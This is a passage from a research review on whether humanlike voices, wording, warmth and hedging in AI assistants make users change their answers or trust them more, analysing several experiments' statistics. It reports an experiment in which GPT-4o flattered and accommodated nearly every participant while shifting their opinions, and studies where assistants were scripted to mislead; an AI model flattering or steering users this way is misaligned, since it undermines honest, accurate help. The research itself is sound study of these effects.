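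Nass and colleagues concluded that teaming up with a computer has the same effects as teaming up with a person. However, their experiment had no human teammates for comparison, and being evaluated together gives people a practical reason to coordinate. A team prize also more than doubled conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment. The computer in Nass and colleagues' study communicated only in plain text, so the study couldn't show whether a more humanlike one would have had more influence.

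### Credibility

A user may also change her answer because she thinks the assistant is more likely to be right. This is informational conformity, and it doesn't require a humanlike manner. Schreuter and colleagues consider it one of the main reasons people followed their quiz assistant. Participants may have assumed the assistant could look things up online.

A little probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose a question has two options, the user thinks her own answer has a probability p of being right, and she expects the assistant to be right on such questions with probability a. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, then

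odds in favour of her own answer = p(1 − a) ÷ ((1 − p)a)

These odds fall below 1 when a is greater than p, so she should then switch. A user who is 60% sure of her answer should keep it if she expects the assistant to be right 55% of the time, and switch if she expects 65%. A natural voice could raise her estimate from 55% to 65% if she takes it as a sign of better technology. If she already expects 90%, the voice can't change her decision.

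If users defer to an assistant only because they find it credible, humanlike cues can still increase deference, but only by changing how accurate users think the assistant is. The effect should be largest when a user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy is close to her confidence in her own answer, and it should disappear if she knows the assistant's real accuracy. Credibility can also combine with a social response. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* considers two ways humanlike cues might lead to trust in health information, through source credibility and through social presence, the sense that another responsive being is there.

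### Identification

People also accept answers partly because they like the source and want to stay close to it, which Kelman called identification. Schreuter and colleagues suggest that a human voice may encourage identification because it sounds more like the user's own, which makes the user feel a connection. If so, a human voice should influence users more than a robotic one, even when they think both assistants are equally accurate.

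Language models can make people feel close to them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in text conversations based on a procedure for making strangers feel close quickly. In the emotionally engaging conversations, a language model's replies created more closeness than replies from real people, but only when the researchers labelled the model as human. The model apparently had this advantage because it disclosed more about itself. Users of an assistant normally know that it is an AI, which probably limits how far they identify with it.

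The evidence that identification changes answers is weak so far. In Nass and colleagues' desert task, the "blue team" label didn't make students feel more like a team or bring their rankings closer to the computer's. Oleksa had a chatbot treat the user's dilemma as a shared problem and found no overall increase in the weight of advice, although participants barely noticed the difference in wording. Both experiments were short. Oleksa points out that a relationship can't form in a single online session, so identification may matter more for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year.

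### Attributed mind

A user can be polite to a machine out of habit without thinking it has a mind. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) makes this distinction when discussing an earlier study, in which people rated a simple AI system's irony as about as intentional as a person's. The participants may have been interpreting the irony as they usually would, without believing that the system meant anything. In the fourth explanation, a humanlike manner leads users to actually believe that the assistant has thoughts or feelings, and they then take its answers more seriously.

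Psychologists divide beliefs about an AI's mind into those about intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and planning, and those about experience, such as emotions and sensations. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, compared both with people's actual decisions. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before, so it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. Even so, participants switched in 58% of disagreements, which left their accuracy almost unchanged.

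Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Those who credited it with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity to have experiences took it slightly less often. The data were about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings had no relationship with advice-taking than if they had a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, though they note that feelings might count in its favour on personal questions.

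The study is correlational, and it didn't vary how humanlike the adviser was. Its clearest result fits the credibility explanation just as well, because someone who thinks an assistant remembers and reasons well will expect it to be right. The attributed-mind explanation differs in the role it gives to feelings and consciousness, and the results on those were evidence against it.

People's beliefs about an assistant's mind can change without any change to the assistant. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a control group saw no video. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to the models. In a follow-up with 604 people, the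 machine video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. In the first study, however, this video had not changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models. It may have made participants more careful in some other way, perhaps because it explained how the models generate text.

### Why a humanlike manner might backfire

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they are almost but not quite human and make people uneasy. Mori called this dip in affinity the uncanny valley. *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) describes a mathematical model in which the dip results from conflicting cues, such as a human face with a mechanical voice. If users avoid or distrust an assistant that makes them uneasy, an almost human voice should reduce conformity.

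There is less evidence for an uncanny valley in voices alone. Schreuter and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that characters seemed eerie when their face and voice differed in realism. But when Baird and colleagues compared a range of voices in 2018, listeners preferred the more humanlike ones. An assistant without a face gives users fewer cues that could conflict. Gray and Wegner proposed in 2012 that humanlike machines may also seem eerie because they seem able to feel. This would fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who attributed a greater capacity for experience to ChatGPT took less of its advice.

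Moore (2016), in *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, argued that as a spoken system becomes more flexible, it gets easier to use until people no longer know what they can say to it, and then usability collapses. Moore called this the habitability gap. A natural voice makes it worse because it suggests abilities that the rest of the system lacks. Moore proposed designing the whole system around its weakest component, which for the assistants of the time meant giving them a robotic voice. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019) also warns that humanlike voices lead users to overestimate a device's linguistic and cognitive abilities.

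Moore was explaining why few people used voice assistants regularly. If the argument also applies to conformity, users who overestimate an assistant should follow it too much at first. Once it disappoints them, they may trust it less than they would have trusted a robotic one. A ten-minute experiment that never reveals the correct answers would only capture the initial overreliance.

Moore had in mind the Siri of the mid-2010s, which often failed to understand a request. Current assistants can talk about almost anything, so a natural voice no longer leads users to overestimate their conversational ability. But they still make factual errors, and they state them as fluently as correct answers. An assistant can therefore still sound more reliable than it is, and users may not notice for a long time.

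### Warmth and competence

If credibility matters most, an assistant that seems competent should gain more trust than one that seems warm. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied competence and warmth separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 interactions (2,070 in total) with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each participant discussed one topic: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

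The researchers prompted the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, minimal, medium or maximal competence. 58 participants saw each of the nine combinations in two interactions before rating the chatbot on seven-point scales. The other 57 participants went through the same procedure with cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) instead of warmth and competence. The table shows how much the average rating rose between the minimal and the maximal level.

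| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 1.3 | Not significant | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Trust | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 | Not significant |
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | Not significant |
| Closeness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence did not. Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so an assistant that is already fairly friendly would gain little from being friendlier. Participants also found the chatbot more human when they discussed lifestyle or relationships than when they discussed biology or history, but they did not trust it more.

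The comparison somewhat favors competence over warmth. A chatbot instructed to show minimal competence probably gave worse answers, which people have good reason to trust less, whereas warmth mostly affects manner. The prompts also blurred the two by listing trustworthiness as a warm trait and confidence as a competent one. Participants rated the warmer chatbot as slightly more competent (by 0.4 points), which could account for part of its small gain in trust. Because each participant saw all nine versions in turn, the differences were probably more obvious than they would be to someone who uses a single assistant.

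The main limitation is that Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings and never gave participants a chance to adopt or reject the chatbot's answer to a question. This matters because Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to take its advice. Kadambi and colleagues' results are best read as evidence about the early steps of each explanation. Warmth makes an assistant seem more human and somewhat closer, but it adds much less to trust than competence does.

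### What each explanation predicts

Comparing a human voice with a robotic one would help to separate the explanations, as would comparing one adviser with several who agree. Under the credibility explanation, a user who is 80% sure of her answer and expects each adviser to be right 70% of the time should keep her answer if one adviser disagrees, because the odds are still 12 to 7 in her favour. If two independent advisers disagree with her, the odds drop to 36 to 49 and she should switch. A second copy of the same model would add little evidence, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

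The remaining comparison is between public answers, which the assistant appears to receive, and private answers, which it does not. The 1994 politeness experiment included a similar comparison, in which some students were sent to another computer. The table shows the expected effect of each change on conformity, and its last row combines the uncanny valley and Moore's argument.

| Explanation | Human instead of robotic voice | Several agreeing advisers instead of one | Public instead of private answers |
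|---|---|---|---|
| Social habit | Probably more, though plain text should have some effect | More | More |
| Credibility | No change, unless the voice alters believed accuracy | More, if the advisers seem independent | No change |
| Identification | More | Little change, since closeness matters more than number | Somewhat more |
| Attributed mind | More if the voice suggests intelligence, less if it suggests feelings | More, if each seems to think for itself | More, if the assistant seems able to judge the user |
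| Mismatched cues or expectations | Less if the voice is eerie; more and later less if it raises false expectations | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

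## Whether a humanlike voice makes people conform more

The most direct test is the quiz experiment by Schreuter and colleagues, in which 163 people got advice from an assistant as text, in a robotic voice or in a human voice. People who heard the human voice changed more answers than people who read the advice. Those who heard the robotic voice fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group, so the cause could be the human sound or speech itself. Other experiments have mostly compared speech with text, or one voice with another. On balance, they suggest that speech matters more than how human it sounds, though several found no advantage for speech.

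### The quiz experiment

Schreuter and colleagues recruited people through social channels and email, and everyone took the quiz on their own phone, tablet or computer. It had 20 multiple-choice questions, with 30 seconds for each. After participants first answered a question, the assistant gave a hint and the question reappeared with their answer still selected, so changing it took a deliberate click. Participants did not see the correct answers during the quiz.

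The researchers had written every hint in advance, with no AI involved, and for some questions the program chose between two hints depending on the first answer. Fifty-five participants read the hints, 54 heard them from Samantha, a synthetic American voice included with Apple's macOS, and the other 54 heard recordings of a voice actor. She recorded the hints as a list of sentences without knowing the questions, so that her tone could not reveal anything. She sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm" to sound more natural.

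The hints were meant to make people doubt themselves. One question was how many rings are on the Olympic flag. The assistant explained that the rings represent the continents and added, "According to my resources there are seven continents." Anyone who had correctly answered five now had a reason to pick seven, which was also an option. Another question was how many boys are in a class of 65 with two-thirds as many girls as boys. The correct answer is 39, but the assistant remarked that two-thirds of 65 is 43.3, and 43 was one of the options. People who chose Earth as the third planet from the sun got only the reply "I think the answer is incorrect".

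| | Text | Robotic voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 55 | 54 | 54 |
| Average share of answers changed | 19.4% | 23.1% | 30.0% |
| Standard deviation | 17.9 | 18.9 | 24.3 |
| Equivalent number of changes in 20 questions | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

The human voice led participants to change about two more answers in 20 than text did. Across all three groups, 89% of participants changed at least one answer. The number of changed answers varied a lot within each group, and the way the assistant delivered its hints accounts for only 4.4% of the total variation.

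### What the statistics support

The next table compares each pair of groups, with a correction for making three comparisons. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voice and text | 10.6 | 1.3 to 19.9 | .021 |
| Human voice and robotic voice | 6.9 | −2.5 to 16.2 | .196 |
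| Robotic voice and text | 3.7 | −5.6 to 13.1 | .608 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and its interval is wide, ranging from a quarter of an answer to four answers in 20 questions.

Schreuter and colleagues draw two incompatible conclusions from the other rows. In their discussion, they infer from the lack of a significant difference between the voices that the sound of the voice doesn't affect conformity. In their conclusion, they argue that the voices do differ, because only the human one produced significantly more conformity than text. Neither conclusion follows, because the 6.9-point gap between the voices, with an interval from −2.5 to 16.2, is compatible with no effect and with a large one, and the human voice can differ significantly from text without differing significantly from the robotic voice. Schreuter makes a stronger claim in the abstract of an earlier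 thesis about the experiment, *Conformity with Conversational Assistants*, where one sentence states that a human voice makes people more likely to conform and also reports no significant difference between the voices.

The two voice groups together changed about 7 percentage points more of their answers than the text group. This difference is barely significant at the 5% level without a correction for multiple comparisons. Combining the groups would make sense if speech of any kind were the cause, so the data fit an effect of speech about as well as an effect of sounding human.

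The article's text misprints the F statistic for the overall test of the three groups. It gives F(2, 160) = 5.14, p = .026, but the article's table gives F = 3.725 with the same p-value. The table's other entries confirm 3.725, since dividing the variation between groups (1571.4) by the variation within them (421.9) gives that value. It also fits p = .026, whereas an F of 5.14 would mean a p-value of about .007. The evidence is therefore weaker than an F of 5.14 would indicate.

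The researchers put the experiment's statistical power at .66, meaning a study of this size would detect an effect as large as the one they observed about two times in three. They calculated this from the observed effect, so if the true effect is smaller, the power was lower. An experiment with this much variation would need to be much larger, with about 140 people per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.9 points between the two voices, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

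Participants who said they had technological knowledge about AI changed fewer answers than those who did not (p = .045). Among the 119 people without such knowledge, those with the human voice again changed more answers than those with text (p = .047). The 32 people with such knowledge showed no significant difference, but this doesn't establish that expertise protects people from a persuasive voice, because each of the three groups had only about 11 of them, far too few to rule out an effect. A questionnaire about how readily people conform in daily life did not predict how many answers they changed.

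### What counted as conformity

No group in the quiz answered twice without advice, so we don't know how many of the changes the assistant caused. If people who are 74% confident reconsider 26% of their answers and then pick one of the four options at random, they would change about 19.5% of their answers without an assistant (0.26 × 0.75), as many as the text group did. Real players would probably change fewer, especially with their first answer still selected. Still, the text group can't serve as the baseline for whether people conform at all, although Schreuter and colleagues used it that way. Comparing the groups is safer, since people should change their answers on their own about equally often in all three.

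The researchers also counted every change as conformity, whatever the new answer was. Someone who heard a fact about Beijing and switched to Tokyo would count as having conformed. The article describes the advice as "never hinting towards the correct answer", but its appendix contains several hints that do. People who thought that Asia had the most countries learned that Africa, the correct answer, has 54. For the most widely spoken language, the hint was that Mandarin has the most native speakers, and the answer key lists Mandarin. The hint about the purpose of a fathometer was that a fathom is a nautical unit of length, which points to the correct answer, measuring the depth of the sea. Some participants who followed the assistant must have improved their score, so the result is evidence about how often people change their minds, not a rate of over-reliance.

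The assistant never confirmed an answer either. Attentive participants may have noticed that it objected to everything and started to discount its objections. An assistant that usually agrees with its user might have more influence when it objects.

The groups differed in more than the sound of the voice. The actor also said "oh" and "uhm", and it's unclear whether this raised or lowered conformity. Research by Kirkland and colleagues, cited in a 2026 paper on voice design, found that such pauses affect how confident a speaker seems, so an "uhm" could make an assistant sound both more human and less sure of its facts. The comparison also used only one actor and one synthetic voice, and people may have found this actor pleasant or easy to follow.

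Language may also have affected the results. The quiz was in English, but only 32% of the participants who gave their location lived in English-speaking countries, and the researchers did not ask about first languages. Non-native speakers may find hints harder to understand in a synthetic voice than in an actor's, which would make the synthetic voice less persuasive.

### Natural and synthetic voices

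Schreuter and colleagues name Lee (2010), *The more humanlike, the better?*, as the earlier experiment closest to theirs. In it, people played a trivia game with a computer that used either synthetic speech or recorded human speech, and that gave either flattering or generic feedback. Schreuter and colleagues report that players conformed more to the human-sounding voice. Flattery didn't work better in that voice, as it should have if a human voice strengthens social habits, so the extra conformity probably had some other cause. One possible cause is that the quality of synthetic speech at the time made the computer seem less capable.

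Speech synthesis has improved much since then. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a humanlike voice still has an advantage when both voices are modern. The 81 participants each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI recommendation, with no text on the screen, and chose again. The recommendation agreed with the participant's first choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest.

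The humanlike voice came from ElevenLabs, a company that makes speech software, and included audible breaths and the German hesitation "ähm". The researchers made the machine-like voice by lowering the pitch of a Microsoft voice and slowing it slightly. Both voices read the same explanations at the same loudness, and each participant heard both.

When the AI contradicted them, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no significant difference to how often they changed it, although participants perceived the two voices as markedly different. This fits the credibility explanation, since lay people may already expect a diagnostic AI to know much more than they do, whatever it sounds like.

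The result is weaker evidence against a voice effect than it may seem. Each voice contradicted participants in only 162 cases, so the difference between the voices has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. A gap as large as the 6.9 points found in the quiz experiment would fit within that margin. Most participants also came from the researchers' own networks. The cases had no medically validated correct answer, so the 45.7% doesn't show how often people gave up a correct diagnosis.

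People can judge equally artificial voices differently depending on how they speak. Dubiel and colleagues (2020) had people book flights with an assistant whose synthetic voice was built either from recordings of debaters or from audiobooks. People rated the debating voice as more truthful and more involved. A survey cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people generally like humanlike voices more and often find them more trustworthy, but that the evidence on whether such voices are more persuasive is inconsistent.

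### Speech and text

The largest body of evidence that speech has an effect concerns recommendations rather than factual questions. In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) had 396 people choose among three options, one of them recommended, in various product categories. The recommendation was spoken or written and came from Google or another source. Google's spoken recommendations used an automated voice, while the others used a human voice. People followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones, whichever source they came from.

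In their second experiment, 724 people got spoken, handwritten or typed recommendations. They followed the spoken ones more than the handwritten ones, even though they saw the speaker as less human than the writer. This is the clearest sign that speech can influence people without seeming more human than text.

The effect also held when choices had consequences. In another experiment, 778 people chose between two word games and then had to play the one they chose. They were more likely to follow a recommendation from an automated voice than a written one. In a fourth experiment, 592 people heard or read news headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners found the places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did, but they did not believe the headlines more.

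*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), the published paper from this project, covers five experiments with 6,103 adults. It proposes that spoken words create a sense of urgency because they disappear as soon as they are said, and that people respond by taking the recommendation. If so, a transcript on the screen should remove much of the effect. The explanation could also apply to the quiz, where the hints in the two voice groups were transient. But then the robotic voice should have worked about as well as the human one, and the quiz experiment was too small to show whether it did.

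*Not-so Easy Listening*, which describes fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, gives a related explanation. People find it harder to compare options they hear than options they read, because they have to keep them in memory. So they choose the recommended item more often, but they also put off the decision more often. Quiz players can't put off answering, so their difficulty with listening might show up as conformity.

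Other experiments found no advantage for speech. Voorveld and Araujo (2020), in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, asked 180 people to imagine asking an assistant which chocolate to buy for a dessert they were making for friends. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to follow the recommendation averaged 4.63 when it appeared as text on a phone, 4.47 when the phone spoke it and 3.97 when a smart speaker did. Only the difference between the phone text and the smart speaker was statistically significant. People who heard the smart speaker were also the most worried about security, so the device may have discouraged them more than the voice did.

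Ischen (2022) found in *Persuasive agents* that voice assistants and text chatbots had similar effects on people's attitudes to a brand and their willingness to consider buying it. People remembered more of the brand information when they had read it. They also found the text chatbot more humanlike than the voice assistant. Ischen suggests that a voice can sometimes make it more obvious that the speaker is a machine.

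The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Mariadassou and colleagues recorded people's choices between options in front of them at the time. Voorveld and Araujo, and also Ischen, asked about attitudes and intentions, measures that leave time for second thoughts and are less sensitive to urgency. None of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, so they provide little evidence on whether speech makes people abandon answers they know are right.

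### Errors that listeners miss

For factual questions, the best evidence comes from experiments on whether people notice mistakes. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) gave 399 people in Germany six answers to everyday questions, such as how many bones the human body has or what to do on meeting a wolf. Half read the answers as search results, and the other half heard the same words in a smart speaker's voice. Some of the answers were wrong, including advice to feed the wolf. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 398 new participants. The table shows average credibility ratings on a seven-point scale.

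| | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, text | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| First experiment, speech | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Second experiment, text | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Second experiment, speech | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

Listeners and readers rated accurate answers about equally, but listeners marked down inaccurate answers only about half to two-thirds as much as readers did. Even readers rated the inaccurate answers well above the middle of the scale.

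Listeners were also less bothered by missing sources. In the first experiment, readers rated an answer without a source about as low as one from a dubious source, while listeners rated it as high as one from a reputable source. In the second experiment, readers did not mark answers down for missing sources, so this difference between speech and text is less certain than the one for errors.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) separated speech from conversation, which assistants usually combine, in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Across two experiments, 1,222 people read an encyclopedia entry, watched a recording of a chatbot typing its answer, or watched a video of a smart speaker answering aloud. The content was the same in all three versions, and half of the answers contained errors. Some errors were contradictions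 that a careful reader could spot without background knowledge, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate answers less well when they listened to the smart speaker than when they read the encyclopedia. The results for the typing chatbot were less consistent. In the first experiment, people did better with the chatbot than with the speaker and about as well as with the encyclopedia. In the second, they did worse with the chatbot than with the encyclopedia and about as well as with the speaker. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and a conversational style both make errors harder to notice. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports the point about style, since people in that study rated the same false texts as more credible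 when presented as a conversation with a language model than as an article.

In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, yet found specific pieces of information more credible when an assistant presented them. People who say they distrust assistants may therefore still accept what one tells them.

A sense of human presence may have played a part. Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, the smart speaker averaged 3.4 out of seven and the encyclopedia averaged 2.5. People who felt this more strongly also rated the answers as more credible. But the text chatbot, which had no voice, scored about as high as the smart speaker (3.7), so the feeling seems to depend more on the conversational style than on the voice. Listeners may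 also have missed errors because they could not reread a spoken answer, although they did not report putting in less mental effort.

Both studies come from the same institute and share several questions, so they are not fully independent. Participants rated the credibility of answers they had not asked for and never gave their own answers, so the studies can't show how often a spoken error would replace something the listener already knew. If anything, someone who has a correct answer in mind should catch a mistake more easily.

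### Conversations with current assistants

Unlike the scripted voice assistants, today's can hold a conversation and respond to objections. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, ran an experiment with 616 people in Britain on their views about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them spoke for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could interrupt it as they would a person. A control group recorded their own views instead. The model shifted people's opinions towards whichever side the researchers had told it to maintain, although they had not told it to persuade anyone. It also flattered and accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

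There was no typed version of the conversation for comparison. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models persuaded people more than control conversations did, both in text and in speech. But only 24 people took part in the spoken version, and they could read a transcript as they went along. The study did not compare speech with text directly. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing spoken with text-based assistants as sparse.

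Nobody appears to have repeated Schreuter and colleagues' three-way quiz comparison with modern synthetic voices. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared two modern voices but had no text group. Mariadassou and colleagues' first experiment compared text, an automated voice and a human voice, but it was about shopping, and the automated voice always belonged to Google while the human voice never did.

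Researchers running a modern repeat would also have to decide what counts as a robotic voice. In a 2019 study by Jansen, which Schreuter and colleagues describe, listeners heard voices at nine levels from artificial to humanlike. Their average ranking matched the true order, but they hesitated most around the seventh level, where they were about equally likely to call the voice human or not. Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study also easily told the two voices apart, but the researchers had deliberately made one sound mechanical. Neither result shows whether people can tell the best current synthetic voices from a recorded person. If they can't, comparing an actor with a synthetic voice would no longer vary how human the assistant sounds, and any remaining difference in conformity would have to come from the speaking style or from what people have been told about the speaker.

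## Whether humanlike wording makes people conform more

A text-only assistant can sound more human by calling itself "I", admitting doubt, praising a question, talking about what "we" should do or copying the user's way of writing. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) class pronouns, hedges and polite phrases as the simplest humanlike cues in language, because they suggest a mind without requiring the system to have further abilities.

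Of these cues, expressed uncertainty has the clearest effect, and it makes people agree with an assistant less. Experiments in which the assistant used "I" or "we", warmth or a matched writing style have found no reliable increase in conformity, though some were small and others recorded only ratings.

### "I" and "the system"

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking to a mock language model. Everyone got the same answers, but the researchers varied whether they opened with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and whether a synthetic voice also read them aloud. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky a mistake would be and whether they would check it elsewhere. Because participants never gave an answer of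 their own, the experiment measured trust rather than conformity.

The system's use of "I" did not make it seem more human or more trustworthy overall. It raised accuracy ratings for medication and lowered them for careers, with no obvious reason for the difference. The analysis compared each topic with the average of all five, so the rise for medication may explain part of the fall for careers. Only the rise appears in the abstract. The voice had a more consistent effect, raising accuracy ratings on average and making the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point out of 25.

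*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations, using the same two cues. According to Google Research's summary, "I" again had no across-the-board effect, while speech again raised perceived accuracy. The two papers share several authors, a design and perhaps participants, so the second adds less evidence than an independent replication would. Xiao and colleagues write more broadly that reassurance and personal pronouns increase trust in conversations. That may be true of the two together, but the experiments that varied "I" alone do not support it for pronouns.

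In both experiments, "I" appeared only in a single opening phrase, and participants did not have a conversation. Current assistants use "I" throughout a conversation, often to state opinions.

### Expressed uncertainty

Many researchers have called for assistants to admit doubt, so that users rely less on wrong answers. But a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." also sounds human, and Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, suggested that it might backfire by making an assistant seem more trustworthy. They gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Depending on the group, those answers had no hedges, hedges in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or hedges from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers hedged some right answers and some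 wrong ones.

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than those who saw none, had less confidence in it and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from less over-reliance on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. The hedges also appeared on right answers, so participants could not have used them alone to decide which answers to reject. The hedges may have prompted people to check the answers, which they could do by following the links provided or using other sources.

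Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants to answer on their own first, because they expected the questions to be too hard. Some of the recorded agreement is therefore coincidence, and the data can't be used to calculate a switch rate, RAIR or RSR. The comparison between groups is still fair, since coincidental agreement should be about as common in each.

General hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that expressing doubt has an effect only when the assistant says "I". Schreuter and colleagues' quiz likewise didn't establish a difference between its two voices.

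*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The figures, some of which are in the table below, suggest that including "I" in the phrase makes little difference.

| Introductory phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's | 4% |
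| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| It's most likely it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| With high certainty it's | 92% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Phrases without "I" score about the same as first-person phrases of similar strength. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests around 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is probably due to chance, but the gap between phrases that express doubt and phrases that express confidence is far too large for that.

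Kim and colleagues also describe research on human persuasion by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges persuade more in the first person ("I feel like...") than in a general form ("It feels like..."). In the medical experiment, the first-person hedge lowered agreement most, but that hedge ("I'm not sure") casts doubt on something, while "I feel like" tentatively recommends it. Perhaps the first person makes either message somewhat stronger, though neither study tested that.

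A hedge is useful only if the assistant is more often wrong when it hedges. If it hedges at random, people will also drop correct answers, and switching to its answers rarely will hurt them as much as switching often would with a poor assistant. The studies that Kim and colleagues review found that the doubt and confidence expressed by the language models of 2022 and 2023 matched their accuracy poorly. Admitting ignorance is humanlike, but people defer less to an assistant that does it, so not every humanlike trait increases conformity.

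### Warmth and tailoring in a flood decision

Kadambi and colleagues found that warm assistants get slightly better trust ratings, but ratings don't show what people will do. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, also recorded a decision. Their analysis covers 407 people in Britain who read about Harborview, a city the researchers invented so that nobody would have prior knowledge or opinions about it. The city wanted to build a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

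Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used a fixed set of arguments and did not openly disagree with the experts or recommend a decision. Each answer had one sentence, three bullet points and a closing invitation to re-evaluate the budget. Afterwards participants decided and rated their confidence again.

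The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm and whether it tailored its explanations, and gave each of the four combinations to about 100 people. A warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis, while a neutral one did neither. A tailored assistant announced that it would explain the matter in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. People rated the warm assistants as warmer (5.4 against 4.5 out of seven) and noticed the tailoring, so both manipulations worked.

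| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts most. After adjustment for differences between participants, adding warmth alone reduced this effect by 7.7 points, and adding tailoring alone by 7.6. An assistant with both cues was about as persuasive as the plain one, with a nonsignificant difference of 3.6 points (95% interval from 10.2 points less persuasive to 3.0 points more).

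The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. Yazan and colleagues calculated the smallest effects that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, and all three effects they found (warmth alone, tailoring alone and the interaction) were smaller than that. Statistically significant results from such a study tend to overstate the true effect. It is safer to conclude that neither cue made the assistant noticeably more persuasive, and that it could persuade people without either.

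Decisions differed little between the four versions, and the differences could easily be chance. Across all versions, 57% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it then approved it. With about 70 initial approvers per version, however, the margin of error for comparing two versions is roughly 16 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on decisions. A shift of a few points in confidence may also have been too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

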